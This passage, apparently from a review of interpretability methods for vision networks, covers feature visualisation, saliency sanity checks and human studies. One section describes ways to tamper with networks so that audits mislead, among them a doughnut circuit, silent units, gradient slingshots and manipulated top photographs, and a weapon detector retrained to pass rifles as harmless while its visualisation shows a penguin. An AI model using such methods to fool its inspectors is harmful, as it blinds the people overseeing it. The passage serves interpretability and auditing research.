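The correlation depends on where features appear, because it treats each value in a layer separately. The largest layer has 802,816 values, from 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions. Photographers tend to put the cat near the middle, so fur often appears in similar places in two photographs. An optimised picture with pieces of cat scattered over the whole frame would correlate less with either photograph, even if it excited the same channels. Adding up each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the gap comes from different features and how much from the same features in different places.

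Scores in the earliest layers also need care. Where photographs of one class resemble each other barely more than they resemble other images, the score's denominator is tiny. The researchers dropped the few layers in which it was below 0.01, but even when it is 0.02, an error of 0.01 in s_opt changes the score by 0.5.

Low similarity in early layers would not be surprising. A line drawing of a cat has none of the colours or textures of a photograph, yet people recognise it, and drawn curves activated the curve detectors far more than photographs did. Optimised images exaggerate in a similar way. Geirhos and colleagues accept that these images may differ from photographs in low-level features, but object that the mismatch continues into layers whose units respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat and a photograph of one should produce similar activity. I think this is the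 strongest part of their case, though the problem of position affects it too.

They also checked whether the optimised pictures failed only because they were unfamiliar to the network, using ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs in the same categories, and NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class within each set still resembled one another more than optimised pictures resembled ImageNet photographs. Unfamiliar subject matter is therefore not enough to explain the result. But this control compares photographs with other photographs from the same collection. Comparing paintings or drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a more relevant test, because it would measure how much similarity remains after a change of style that leaves the subject recognisable.

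*Feature Accentuation* (2024) provides a different kind of comparison. Its method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where a is the chosen response, h is the activity in an earlier layer, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the photograph's activity. The result is a photograph in which whatever excites the unit has become more pronounced. When the researchers ran the layer-by-layer check with Pearson correlation, ordinary optimised pictures failed again and the accentuated photographs passed. With λ at zero, the accentuated images drifted towards the ordinary kind.

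So a network does not always process exaggerated images differently from photographs. However, this result is partly built in, because the penalty directly rewards keeping the photograph's internal activity.

The accentuated images resembled photographs of their class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. If each cat photograph produces a pattern of activity common to all cats plus an equally strong, unrelated pattern of its own, two photographs will correlate at 0.5, but an image that produces only the common pattern will correlate with each photograph at 0.71. The similarity between photographs is therefore not the upper limit that Geirhos and colleagues took it to be, and a score above 1 may simply mean that an image lacks clutter.

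Geirhos and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a new visualisation method should run their layer-by-layer check, but this does not seem to have become common. Görgün and colleagues did not include it in their main evaluation of VITAL, the method that matches features to those of real photographs. VITAL sorts the values in each channel before matching them, which discards their positions, so a picture could match perfectly and still score badly on the check.

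The mismatch does not seem to be confined to InceptionV1 or to early layers. ResNet-50 gave standard optimised pictures the label they were made for only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for pictures made with MACO and 99.9 per cent for those made with VITAL. In the last layer before the output, standard pictures of five dog breeds clustered together, far from the photographs of any breed, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breed. Pictures from an older method, DeepInversion, also fell in the right groups, but people found it hard to see a dog in them, so a picture can match photographs in a late layer without making sense to people.

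### Two ways to build in a false picture

If a network processes optimised images differently from photographs, someone could use the difference to control what the optimised images show. Geirhos and colleagues did this by adding six units to InceptionV1. They wanted a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut when someone visualises it.

Three of the six units read the image. D responds to doughnuts, F responds to feathers, and E is a detector that returns 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image. Two further units, B and C, combine these signals, and A is the unit that the auditor inspects. With ReLU again turning negative values into zero, and k a very large number, the wiring amounts to

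B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

The table follows two images through the circuit, with k = 1,000 and invented activations.

| Image | D (doughnut) | F (feather) | E (detector) | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 2 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Image during a search | 5 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

For photographs, A copies the feather unit. During a search, it copies the doughnut unit. Since C is stuck at zero, A has the same gradient as D, so every step makes the image look more like a doughnut and the feather unit has no influence.

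The method depends on the detector, which has to work at every stage of a search, from the initial noise to the finished picture. The researchers trained a small network on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from various stages of searches. It classified 99.49 per cent of the test images correctly. It was just as accurate when they switched off the random shifts and rotations normally used in a search, although this changed the pictures considerably.

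They could give each class the picture of another class by copying the circuit for every output. When they replaced D with a single filter the size of the whole image, filled with the pixel values of the Mona Lisa, the search returned a version of the painting. Using the circuit on all the outputs at once reduced InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent, because the detector occasionally misclassifies a photograph as an optimised image.

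Their other method needs no detector, because a search usually drives a unit far beyond anything that photographs achieve. In a layer of ResNet-50, they added a second term to each unit's output y:

new output = y + ReLU(z − t)

Here z is the response of an extra filter, and the threshold t is high enough that z does not exceed it for any photograph tested. If z never rises above 10 for photographs, t can be 10, and the extra term is zero for all of them. A search that pushes z to 40 adds 30 to the output. The extra filter combines the unit's original filter with a strong unrelated pattern, so a search that begins by exciting the original unit eventually makes the extra term positive, and the unrelated pattern then dominates the search.

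The researchers called these additions silent units. With them, all 512 units in the layer produced nearly the same picture, while accuracy on ImageNet did not change. The manipulated network also gave the same labels as the original for all 10,000 ImageNet-V2 photographs and all 5,878 NINCO photographs.

Both tricks have obvious countermeasures. An inspector could notice the extra components, and a search that stopped before activation reached the levels photographs produce might never switch on a silent unit. Geirhos and colleagues expect a determined attacker to adapt, as attackers have adapted to defences against adversarial examples.

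### False pictures without extra parts

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, removed the most visible clue by changing only the network's weights. Their attacker knows roughly where searches begin and chooses the picture q* where they should end. The attacker then retrains the network so that, along the route between the two, the unit's gradient at any point q is

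γ(q* − q)

for some positive constant γ. This gradient always points at the chosen picture and shrinks as the search approaches it. One step of size η gives

q ← (1 − ηγ)q + ηγq*

so each step closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. With ηγ = 0.1, half a per cent of the distance is left after 50 steps. The proof that the search converges covers plain gradient ascent without blurring or random movement, and they tested the usual restrictions by experiment.

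Retraining aims to create the false gradient along the route while preserving the network's activity on photographs. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the weight on preservation. In one test, the researchers tried to make images optimised for ResNet-50's "wolf spider" output show a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. They used CLIP to measure how closely the resulting images matched the target.

| Weight on preservation (α) | Accuracy on photographs | Similarity to the target |
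|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.13% | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 76.07% | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.13% | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.52% | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 21.97% | 0.60 |

At α = 0.64, the deception lowered accuracy by one percentage point. It was incomplete, since the pictures contained the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball but did not reproduce the composition. Small networks with simple searches gave near-perfect copies of the target. Among networks of the same general design, larger ones lost less accuracy when manipulated. The narrowest lost between 30 and 51 percentage points, and the widest lost between 2 and 5.

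In a second experiment, Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector on top of CLIP and trained it to label assault rifles as harmless. In the original network, the optimised image for the rifle feature clearly showed a rifle, so an auditor who saw that this feature pushed the answer towards "no weapon" would find the fault. After they manipulated the network, the image showed a penguin. The detector still labelled every rifle as harmless, and its accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.30 to 98.04 per cent.

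The penguin image was not entirely false, though, because the manipulation also made the feature respond slightly to photographs of penguins. Before the manipulation, the feature was no better than chance at telling penguin photographs from others. Afterwards, it responded more strongly to a random penguin photograph than to a random other photograph 62 per cent of the time.

Photographs still revealed the rifle feature's main function. Of the 100 photographs that activated it most, about 91 were the same before and after, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider output, about 72 were the same, but the photograph that activated it most now showed a Dalmatian. Bareeva and colleagues therefore recommend comparing optimised pictures with the photographs that activate a unit most.

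### Manipulating the photographs instead

That defence fails if the attacker changes which photographs rank highest. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, retrained AlexNet to do this while penalising any change in its final answers. In one attack, they weakened the response of every channel in a layer to the ten photographs that had activated it most, so that other photographs replaced them. In another, they pushed pictures of goldfish to the top of the list for many channels at once. AlexNet lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy in either attack.

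A channel could lose its old photographs simply because another channel had taken over its function. The researchers looked for this and found little sign of it. For a single channel, an even simpler solution is to switch it off, which loses only 0.2 points. They therefore concentrated on attacking whole layers, where switching everything off would ruin the network.

The goldfish attack left most of each channel's behaviour intact. On average, about 83 per cent of image pairs kept their order when ranked by how strongly they excited a channel. The goldfish did excite these channels, so the lists of the ten most exciting photographs were accurate, but they had become a poor guide to how the channels responded to other images. An optimised doughnut for a feather unit misleads in a different way, because no photograph produces the response it shows.

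Nanfack and colleagues also showed how such lists could hide bias. They retrained AlexNet so that 200 units related to people responded more evenly to men and women. For one unit, the balance between men and women in its top 30 photographs nearly doubled. Yet the gap between men and women in how often the network recognised a baseball player fell only from 77 to 73 percentage points.

The goldfish attack hardly changed the optimised pictures, and one still suggested cats when most of the top photographs were goldfish. Gradient slingshots do the opposite. They change the optimised picture but leave most of the top photographs unchanged, so an auditor who looked at both would notice either attack. But *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes an attack called ProxPulse that changes both without reducing accuracy. In AlexNet, at least half the channels in each layer of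 the set feeding the attacked unit remained after the attack. This might give an auditor something else to check, though keeping half the channels is a loose standard for similarity.

### What tampering shows about honest networks

These attacks show that a network's behaviour on photographs does not determine what its optimised pictures will look like. Two networks can label almost every photograph identically, yet optimised pictures from one can show feathers while those from the other show a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a regulator who did not train the model should not rely on such pictures, which seems right when the developer has something to hide.

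The attacks prove much less about a network that nobody has tampered with. In every false picture described here, a person supplied the content, by connecting a doughnut unit, storing a painting in a filter or aiming the gradient at a penguin. Ordinary training doesn't reward a feather unit for producing a picture of a doughnut. But it leaves a network's responses to images unlike photographs largely unconstrained, as Hein and colleagues' experiments with noise showed, and the attacks exploit that freedom. Without tampering, an optimised picture is more likely to contain extra textures, missing parts or illegible patterns than to show the wrong object clearly, though nobody has measured how often each occurs. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a function's maximum alone guarantees little about the rest of the function, but they leave open how often training produces the functions in their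 counterexamples.

Their detector provides better evidence about unmodified networks than the circuit around it does, because it learned to recognise images from an unmodified InceptionV1. Without retraining, it was also 99.19 per cent accurate on a robust ResNet-50, so the clearer images that robust networks produce are still easy to tell from photographs. However, the detector uses pixels and may rely on colours or textures that are irrelevant to the unit under study, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of internal activity.

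An optimised image can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the network and the image passes the layer-by-layer check. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. An optimised image of a cow in a meadow might activate the same units as those photographs at every layer, yet wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. Showing the network a cow on a beach and an empty field would reveal the mistake.

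## What can a maximum or a gradient tell us about the whole function?

We can know where a function is highest, and how high it gets, and still know almost nothing else about it. For example, as x goes from 0 to 1, both x and x²⁰ rise continuously from 0 to 1. A perfect search for the maximum would therefore return x = 1 for both. But at x = 0.9, x is 0.90 and x²⁰ is only 0.12. A unit that behaved like x would give more than half its maximum response over half of the range, while one that behaved like x²⁰ would do so only over the last 3.4 per cent.

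### Predicting a function from its extremes

Geirhos and colleagues turned this problem into theorems. They scale pixel values and responses to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that a perfect search has found both the most and the least exciting input:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

A person who has these four items may use any rule D to predict f(x) from them for every x. The theorems concern the largest error over all inputs, ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞.

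Proposition 1 gives a modest guarantee. There is a rule D that satisfies, for every f,

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The rule is to predict the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum everywhere, which makes no use of the pictures.

Theorem 1 states that no rule is sure to do better. For every rule D and every neural network f, there is another network f′ with the same four items, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

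‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

Theorem 2 concerns an easier question, whether f(x) lies above or below the midpoint m = (f_min + f_max)/2. Unless f is constant, there is again an f′ with the same four items for which the rule gets at least one input wrong:

max_x |1[f′(x) > m] − 1[D(Φ(f′))(x) > m]| = 1

Here 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The proof uses two functions. Between x_min and x_max, one stays at f_min until halfway and then climbs in a straight line to f_max. The other reaches f_max by halfway and stays there. At the halfway point their values are f_min and f_max, so any prediction of the value there must be off by at least half the range for one of them. A large enough network can reproduce either function exactly, so knowing that f is a network does not lower this bound.

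Both functions have flat stretches, so their extremes are not unique, but two functions with unique extremes can also share them and still differ widely elsewhere. On the interval from 0 to 1, x²⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)²⁰ each have a single minimum at 0 and a single maximum at 1, yet at x = 0.5 their values are about 0.000001 and 0.999999.

### Which extra knowledge would help

Geirhos and colleagues then asked what else a person would need to know about the function. "No" in the table means there is no guarantee.

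| What we know about f | Can we predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can we tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that predicts some set of data as well as possible | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as inputs increase | No | No |
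| It is convex, so it never rises above a line joining two of its points | No | No |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The functions x and x²⁰ are both rising and convex, so they illustrate two of these rows. Knowing that a function is convex may help a little, because it lowers the theorem's unavoidable error from a half to a quarter of the range. A limit on the slope can help more. If a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and its slope never exceeds 1, the function must be x itself. If the slope can be as high as 2, the two functions from the proof are possible again.

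The car classifier shows how the result for linear functions arises. If both features must lie between 0 and 1, the score 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 is lowest at (0, 0), where it is −1, and highest at (1, 1), where it is 1.5. Swapping the weights leaves both points and their scores unchanged, but it changes the score at (1, 0) from 1 to −0.5. The appendix by Geirhos and colleagues treats a linear function with its minimum at (0, 0) as fully recoverable. These two functions are a counterexample, so the problem is slightly wider than they claim.

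The kind of limit on the inputs also matters. Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of the input instead of limiting each feature separately. Under that limit, the car score is highest at (1.37, 0.34). This point lies in the direction of the weights, and together with the highest and lowest scores it determines the whole function. Geirhos and colleagues note that such a limit could make linear functions predictable, but this does not carry over to deep networks.

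### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems show that optimised pictures can mislead, but not that they usually do. If nine units in ten behaved like x and the tenth like x²⁰, predicting x for every unit would be exactly right for 90 per cent of them, and the theorems would still hold because of the tenth.

The row about networks that predict their data as well as possible comes closest to describing trained networks, but the match is still poor. In the proof, Geirhos and colleagues choose the data to suit the function. They spread the inputs evenly over everything possible, including noise, and use the function itself to set the probability of each label. Nobody trains an image classifier on such data. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily learn, but this does not show that such functions are common.

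The measure of error is also strict, since one bad prediction anywhere counts as failure. In the proof, the bad prediction occurs halfway between two synthetic inputs, at a point that may not correspond to any photograph. For the doughnut circuit described earlier, a prediction from the picture does fail on photographs, but only because the circuit was designed to make it fail.

Anyone who can run a gradient search can also run the network on other inputs, and evaluating the two functions at 0.9 is enough to tell them apart. Finding more high points helps less, because two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ nearby. Geirhos and colleagues say the same argument applies to lists of the photographs that excite a unit most. Photographs that produce weak and moderate responses, like those Cammarata and colleagues examined for the curve detectors, show more of the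 function.

Geirhos and colleagues tried to connect the theory to trained units. If simpler functions are easier to recover, pictures should be more useful for units whose gradient keeps its direction during a search. They measured the angle between successive gradients for 84 units of InceptionV1 and compared it with an existing score of how well people could use each unit's pictures. Over the first few steps, smaller angles went with better scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36. Over all 512 steps the relation weakened, and another measure of the path's straightness had a correlation of only 0.02. They call this evidence preliminary, and since they tried many path lengths, the best result probably overstates the relation.

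### The same predictions with different gradients

A gradient provides information that the maximum doesn't. At x = 1, the slope of x is 1 and the slope of x²⁰ is 20. But a gradient describes a function only near the point where it is calculated. At x = 0.5, the slope of x²⁰ is about 0.00004, too small to suggest that the function will rise to 1 by x = 1.

Gradients of a classifier's logits have a further problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derived from the softmax formula. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so we can add any function g(x) to all of them without changing a single probability. The gradient of every logit does change:

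∂(S_c + g)/∂x = ∂S_c/∂x + ∂g/∂x

The car and truck scores from earlier show how much difference this can make.

| Function added to both scores | Car score | Truck score | Gradient of the car score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 | 2x₁ − x₂ | (2, 0.5) |
| −2x₁ | 0.5x₂ − 1 | −x₂ | (0, 0.5) |
| −4x₁ | −2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 | −2x₁ − x₂ | (−2, 0.5) |

The three classifiers give the same probabilities as each other for every input, but the logit gradient makes x₁ look like strong evidence for a car in one, irrelevant in another, and strong evidence against a car in the third. So a model's predicted probabilities don't determine its logit gradients.

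This objection doesn't apply to gradients of log-probabilities. The gradient of log P_c is ∂S_c/∂x − Σ_j P_j ∂S_j/∂x, and the added ∂g/∂x cancels because the probabilities sum to one. For all three classifiers in the table, the gradient of the log-probability of "car" is P_truck × (0, 1.5). The added term also cancels in the difference between two logits, so that difference is a good choice for asking why a network prefers one class to another.

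This protection holds only if the probabilities match exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a tiny, rapid ripple, such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x), changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by up to 10. They add that when a network is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so small irregularities left by training can dominate the gradient.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a VGG19 convolutional classifier that was modified without changing its final outputs. Maps computed from its logits no longer located a football in a photograph, while maps computed from its probabilities stayed the same. Yet logits often work well when nobody has tampered with the model. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports tests in which gradient-based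 methods located the relevant part of a picture better with logits than with probabilities. If training barely constrains logit gradients, their usefulness needs an explanation.

### A model of the data inside the classifier

Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also contain an implicit model of what the data look like. We can treat the exponential of each logit as an unnormalised probability of a picture and a class together:

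p(x, y = c) = exp(S_c(x))/Z

The constant Z makes the total probability one. It is finite for pictures, because pixel values have limits. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives back the softmax probabilities, so the reading is consistent with everything the classifier predicts. And because neither Z nor the overall frequency of a class depends on x,

∂ log p(x|y = c)/∂x = ∂S_c/∂x

On this reading, a logit's gradient shows how to make a picture more typical of its class, according to the implicit model. Activation maximisation on a logit moves the picture towards a peak in that model's probability density for the class. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes which pictures are probable under that model, but not how it classifies them. The logits therefore already contain a prior over pictures, in the sense of the Bayes formula used earlier for visualisation, but ordinary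 classification training does not directly make that prior correct.

Grathwohl and colleagues made a closely related proposal in 2020, that a classifier is "secretly" an energy-based model. Such a model assigns each input a number called its energy, and lower energy means higher probability. For a classifier, the energy of a picture is

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(S_c(x))

so pictures with large logits count as probable. Training can then improve this model of the data alongside the classifier, and Srinivas and Fleuret cite that work as evidence that doing so can make a network more robust.

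To test their own proposal, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 that differed in how well the implicit model fitted the data. They used score matching, which minimises

E[trace(∇² log p(x)) + ½‖∇ log p(x)‖²]

over the training pictures. This encourages each picture to sit near a peak, where the slope is small and the log-probability curves downwards. Another version of the network did the reverse, and a third simply penalised large gradients. The researchers then made pictures by gradient ascent on the logits and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

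| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Optimised pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| With a penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| With the reverse of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The results fit the proposal, since improving the implicit model made the pictures more recognisable and damaging it made them much less so. But the gradient penalty, which was not designed to model data, did best. Score matching also penalises large gradients, so the benefit may come from smoothness more than from a better model of the data. The ordinary network's implicit model was also poor in a basic way, because it assigned higher probability to noisy pictures than to real ones.

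In another test, they replaced the pixels that a gradient map ranked least important and measured how well the network still classified the pictures. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own maps at identifying pixels that the ordinary network did not need. A map can therefore do well on such a test because it shows where objects usually are, even if it comes from a different network.

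Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that it is best to avoid logit gradients when explaining a classifier. That is sound advice for explaining its probabilities, because a change that raises a logit need not affect the prediction. But the logit is still a quantity that the network computes, and its gradient correctly shows what would raise it.

### Scrambling the weights

An edge detector can produce a convincing saliency map without any network, because the outline of a bird looks like a reasonable explanation for the label "bird". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore proposed a test of whether a map depends on what the network learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each stage. If the map stays the same, it can't explain what the network learned. In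 a companion test, they compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score for each pixel | Passes: the map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's channels by their average gradients, adds them and keeps positive values | Passes: the map changes |
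| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back | Fails: the map hardly changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the previous two maps | Fails: the map hardly changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel by its gradient | Depends on whether the signs are kept |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank picture and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Depends on whether the signs are kept |

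For the last two methods, scrambling just the top layers removed the correlation between the signed maps. With the signs removed, the maps still showed the bird's outline, because multiplying by the picture preserves its structure whatever the gradient is. In a picture of a digit, for example, the black background is zero, so it stays zero in the map.

Adebayo and colleagues used a single convolutional layer to show how edges can appear even without multiplication. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the same ones are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even when the filters are random.

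*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that scrambling the weights changed the maps from every tested method that doesn't modify gradients during backpropagation. But other researchers questioned what it means to pass or fail this test.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of pictures could explain the failures. If a digit is the only thing in a picture, a trained network's map should highlight it, and a random network's map may too. They added shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. They also paired ImageNet photographs so that only one photograph in each pair determined the label. In both cases, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, and its maps clearly differed from those for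 a random network, so the method does depend on the model, at least on these tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise does very well on the test. One common measure of similarity between maps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test records a large change. A program that drew a new random map each time would pass without looking at the network. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so their good results may partly reflect this.

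Binder and colleagues also objected to scrambling from the top. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a pixel, it can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after scrambling. In networks with skip connections, which pass activity around a layer unchanged, scrambling one layer may barely alter the scores either. In their own tests, which covered parts of pictures and measured the effect on predictions, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient. The objection to scrambling from the top explains why maps change little when only some layers are scrambled. It doesn't explain why guided backpropagation hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer, which Yona and Greenfeld's explanation does.

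Researchers still use the test, usually alongside others. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it along with a version that averages over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary check because of the criticism from Binder and colleagues. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still scrambles the whole network but leaves out SSIM. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten randomly chosen layers and separately checks whether shuffling a picture's pixels changes the map.

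*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a map to count as an explanation. A map that never depends on the network explains nothing about it, but even "necessary" needs care, because failing the test on one set of pictures does not establish that a map never depends on the network.

### Keeping the predictions fixed

A method can also pass the weight-scrambling test because it depends on weights that have no effect on predictions. The logit gradients of the three car classifiers come entirely from the weights, so scrambling the weights would change the gradients. Yet the gradients differ between the classifiers even though all three make identical predictions. A complementary test is to rewrite a network without changing its predictions and check whether the explanation stays the same.

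*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) applies this kind of test to gradients with respect to weights. Attention heads in a transformer control how much information passes between positions by multiplying "query" and "key" vectors. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves every output unchanged, but it divides the gradient for the query weights by c and multiplies the gradient for the key weights by c. Kim proved that such rescaling can put the heads in any order of gradient size, provided that none of the gradients is zero.

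This matters when engineers use gradient size to decide which heads to remove. In the most extreme of 14 tests, Kim compared two versions of ELECTRA, a language model trained here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The versions made identical predictions, but ranking their heads by gradient size led to different choices for four of the 22 removals. After pruning, one version was 50.92 per cent accurate, about the level of guessing, and the other was 94.84 per cent accurate. Kim had deliberately rescaled the weights, and the public models in the study were originally only mildly unbalanced. However, even the mildest rescaling tested changed some rankings.

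Rewriting a network without changing its output leaves the input gradients of the loss unchanged, but it can change the gradients with respect to hidden activity. For example, if we double a unit's activity and halve its outgoing weights, the derivative of the output with respect to that unit halves. Comparing hidden units by gradient size alone is therefore unreliable. Multiplying each unit's activity by its gradient removes the effect of this rescaling, because the doubled activity and halved gradient cancel.

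## Do the pictures help people predict a model or find its faults?

Anyone who knows what a unit detects should be able to predict how it will respond to a new photograph. Researchers can therefore test optimised pictures by showing them to people, asking for predictions and counting the correct ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

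P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The second term matters because people often guess well without help. The survey separately defines debugging utility, which counts the errors that people fix.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran such a test on channels inside InceptionV1. In each trial of the main experiment, participants saw reference images that excited a channel strongly and others that excited it very little. They then had to judge which of two new photographs, taken from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, excited it more. The references were either photographs or pictures optimised by the method in *Feature Visualization*.

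The ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised pictures, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the pictures did contain information about the channels. But with photographs, the simple baseline, they were right 92 per cent of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 91 per cent of the time with photographs and 72 per cent with optimised pictures. Photographs also did better when people saw only one reference image, and for both experts and lay people. Channels chosen for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones.

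The task resembles the easier question in Geirhos and colleagues' theorems. They accept that a person may be right about particular units even though no rule works for every function. The extreme photographs also made the task easy. Someone who knows only that a unit peaks at x = 1 can choose correctly between x = 1 and x = 0, whether the unit behaves like x or like x²⁰. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance the pictures allow, and they warn that people may do worse with less extreme photographs.

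Geirhos and colleagues suggest that photographs helped more because the network processes optimised pictures differently. But their evidence comes from output units, and this experiment used channels in the middle of the network. Photographs may also have helped because the correct answer was also a photograph that strongly excited the channel. A participant could have matched its subject or background to the references without knowing what the channel detects. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are supposed to apply to natural images. That justifies the choice of task but doesn't show what the participants had learned.

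### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with part covered by a square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy that excited the unit more. Because both copies came from the same photograph, matching them to the reference images by general resemblance helped little.

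If the causal argument in *Feature Visualization* is right, people should find it easier to tell which part matters from optimised pictures than from photographs. Researchers tested 250 people online, 50 for each of five kinds of reference.

| Reference images | Correct choices between two photographs | Correct choices between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimised pictures | 82% | 67% |
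| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Neither photographs nor optimised pictures now had an advantage over the other, and we would expect the photographs' earlier lead to disappear if resemblance had produced it. Adding optimised pictures to photographs made no clear difference, nor did blurring everything in the photographs except the important part. By the survey's definition, the optimised pictures had a usefulness of only 7 percentage points. Even that may overstate their value, because always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible scored 63 per cent without any reference images.

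Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. The task does have limits, because a large square may cover several features at once, and people tended to do worse when the two copies produced similar responses. Scores also varied widely between units. Participants did well on one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but on most units they were close to chance or just above it.

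### Are newer networks easier to read?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks by asking people to choose between two photographs for each of 80 units per network. It concluded that more capable networks were not necessarily easier to interpret.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later found a problem with comparing networks this way. They repeated the task for two of the nine networks, replacing the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. They could use the weakly exciting references to rule out one answer. In the original study, ResNet-50 had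 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80. Subtracting the new baselines leaves ResNet-50 with 23 points and the transformer with about 26, which reverses their order.

This elimination strategy cannot fully explain why photographs did better in the earlier experiment, because they still did better when Borowski and colleagues tested people without any weakly exciting references.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with two other tasks. In one, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond, and were scored on how strongly that part affected the feature. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. As references, they saw an optimised picture made with MACO, nine photographs and maps of where the feature responded in them. Because these were shown together, the results compare networks but don't show how much the optimised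 picture helped.

The researchers tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled pictures, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained on large collections without category labels and serve as a basis for many tasks.

| Network | Clicking score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence in descriptions, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
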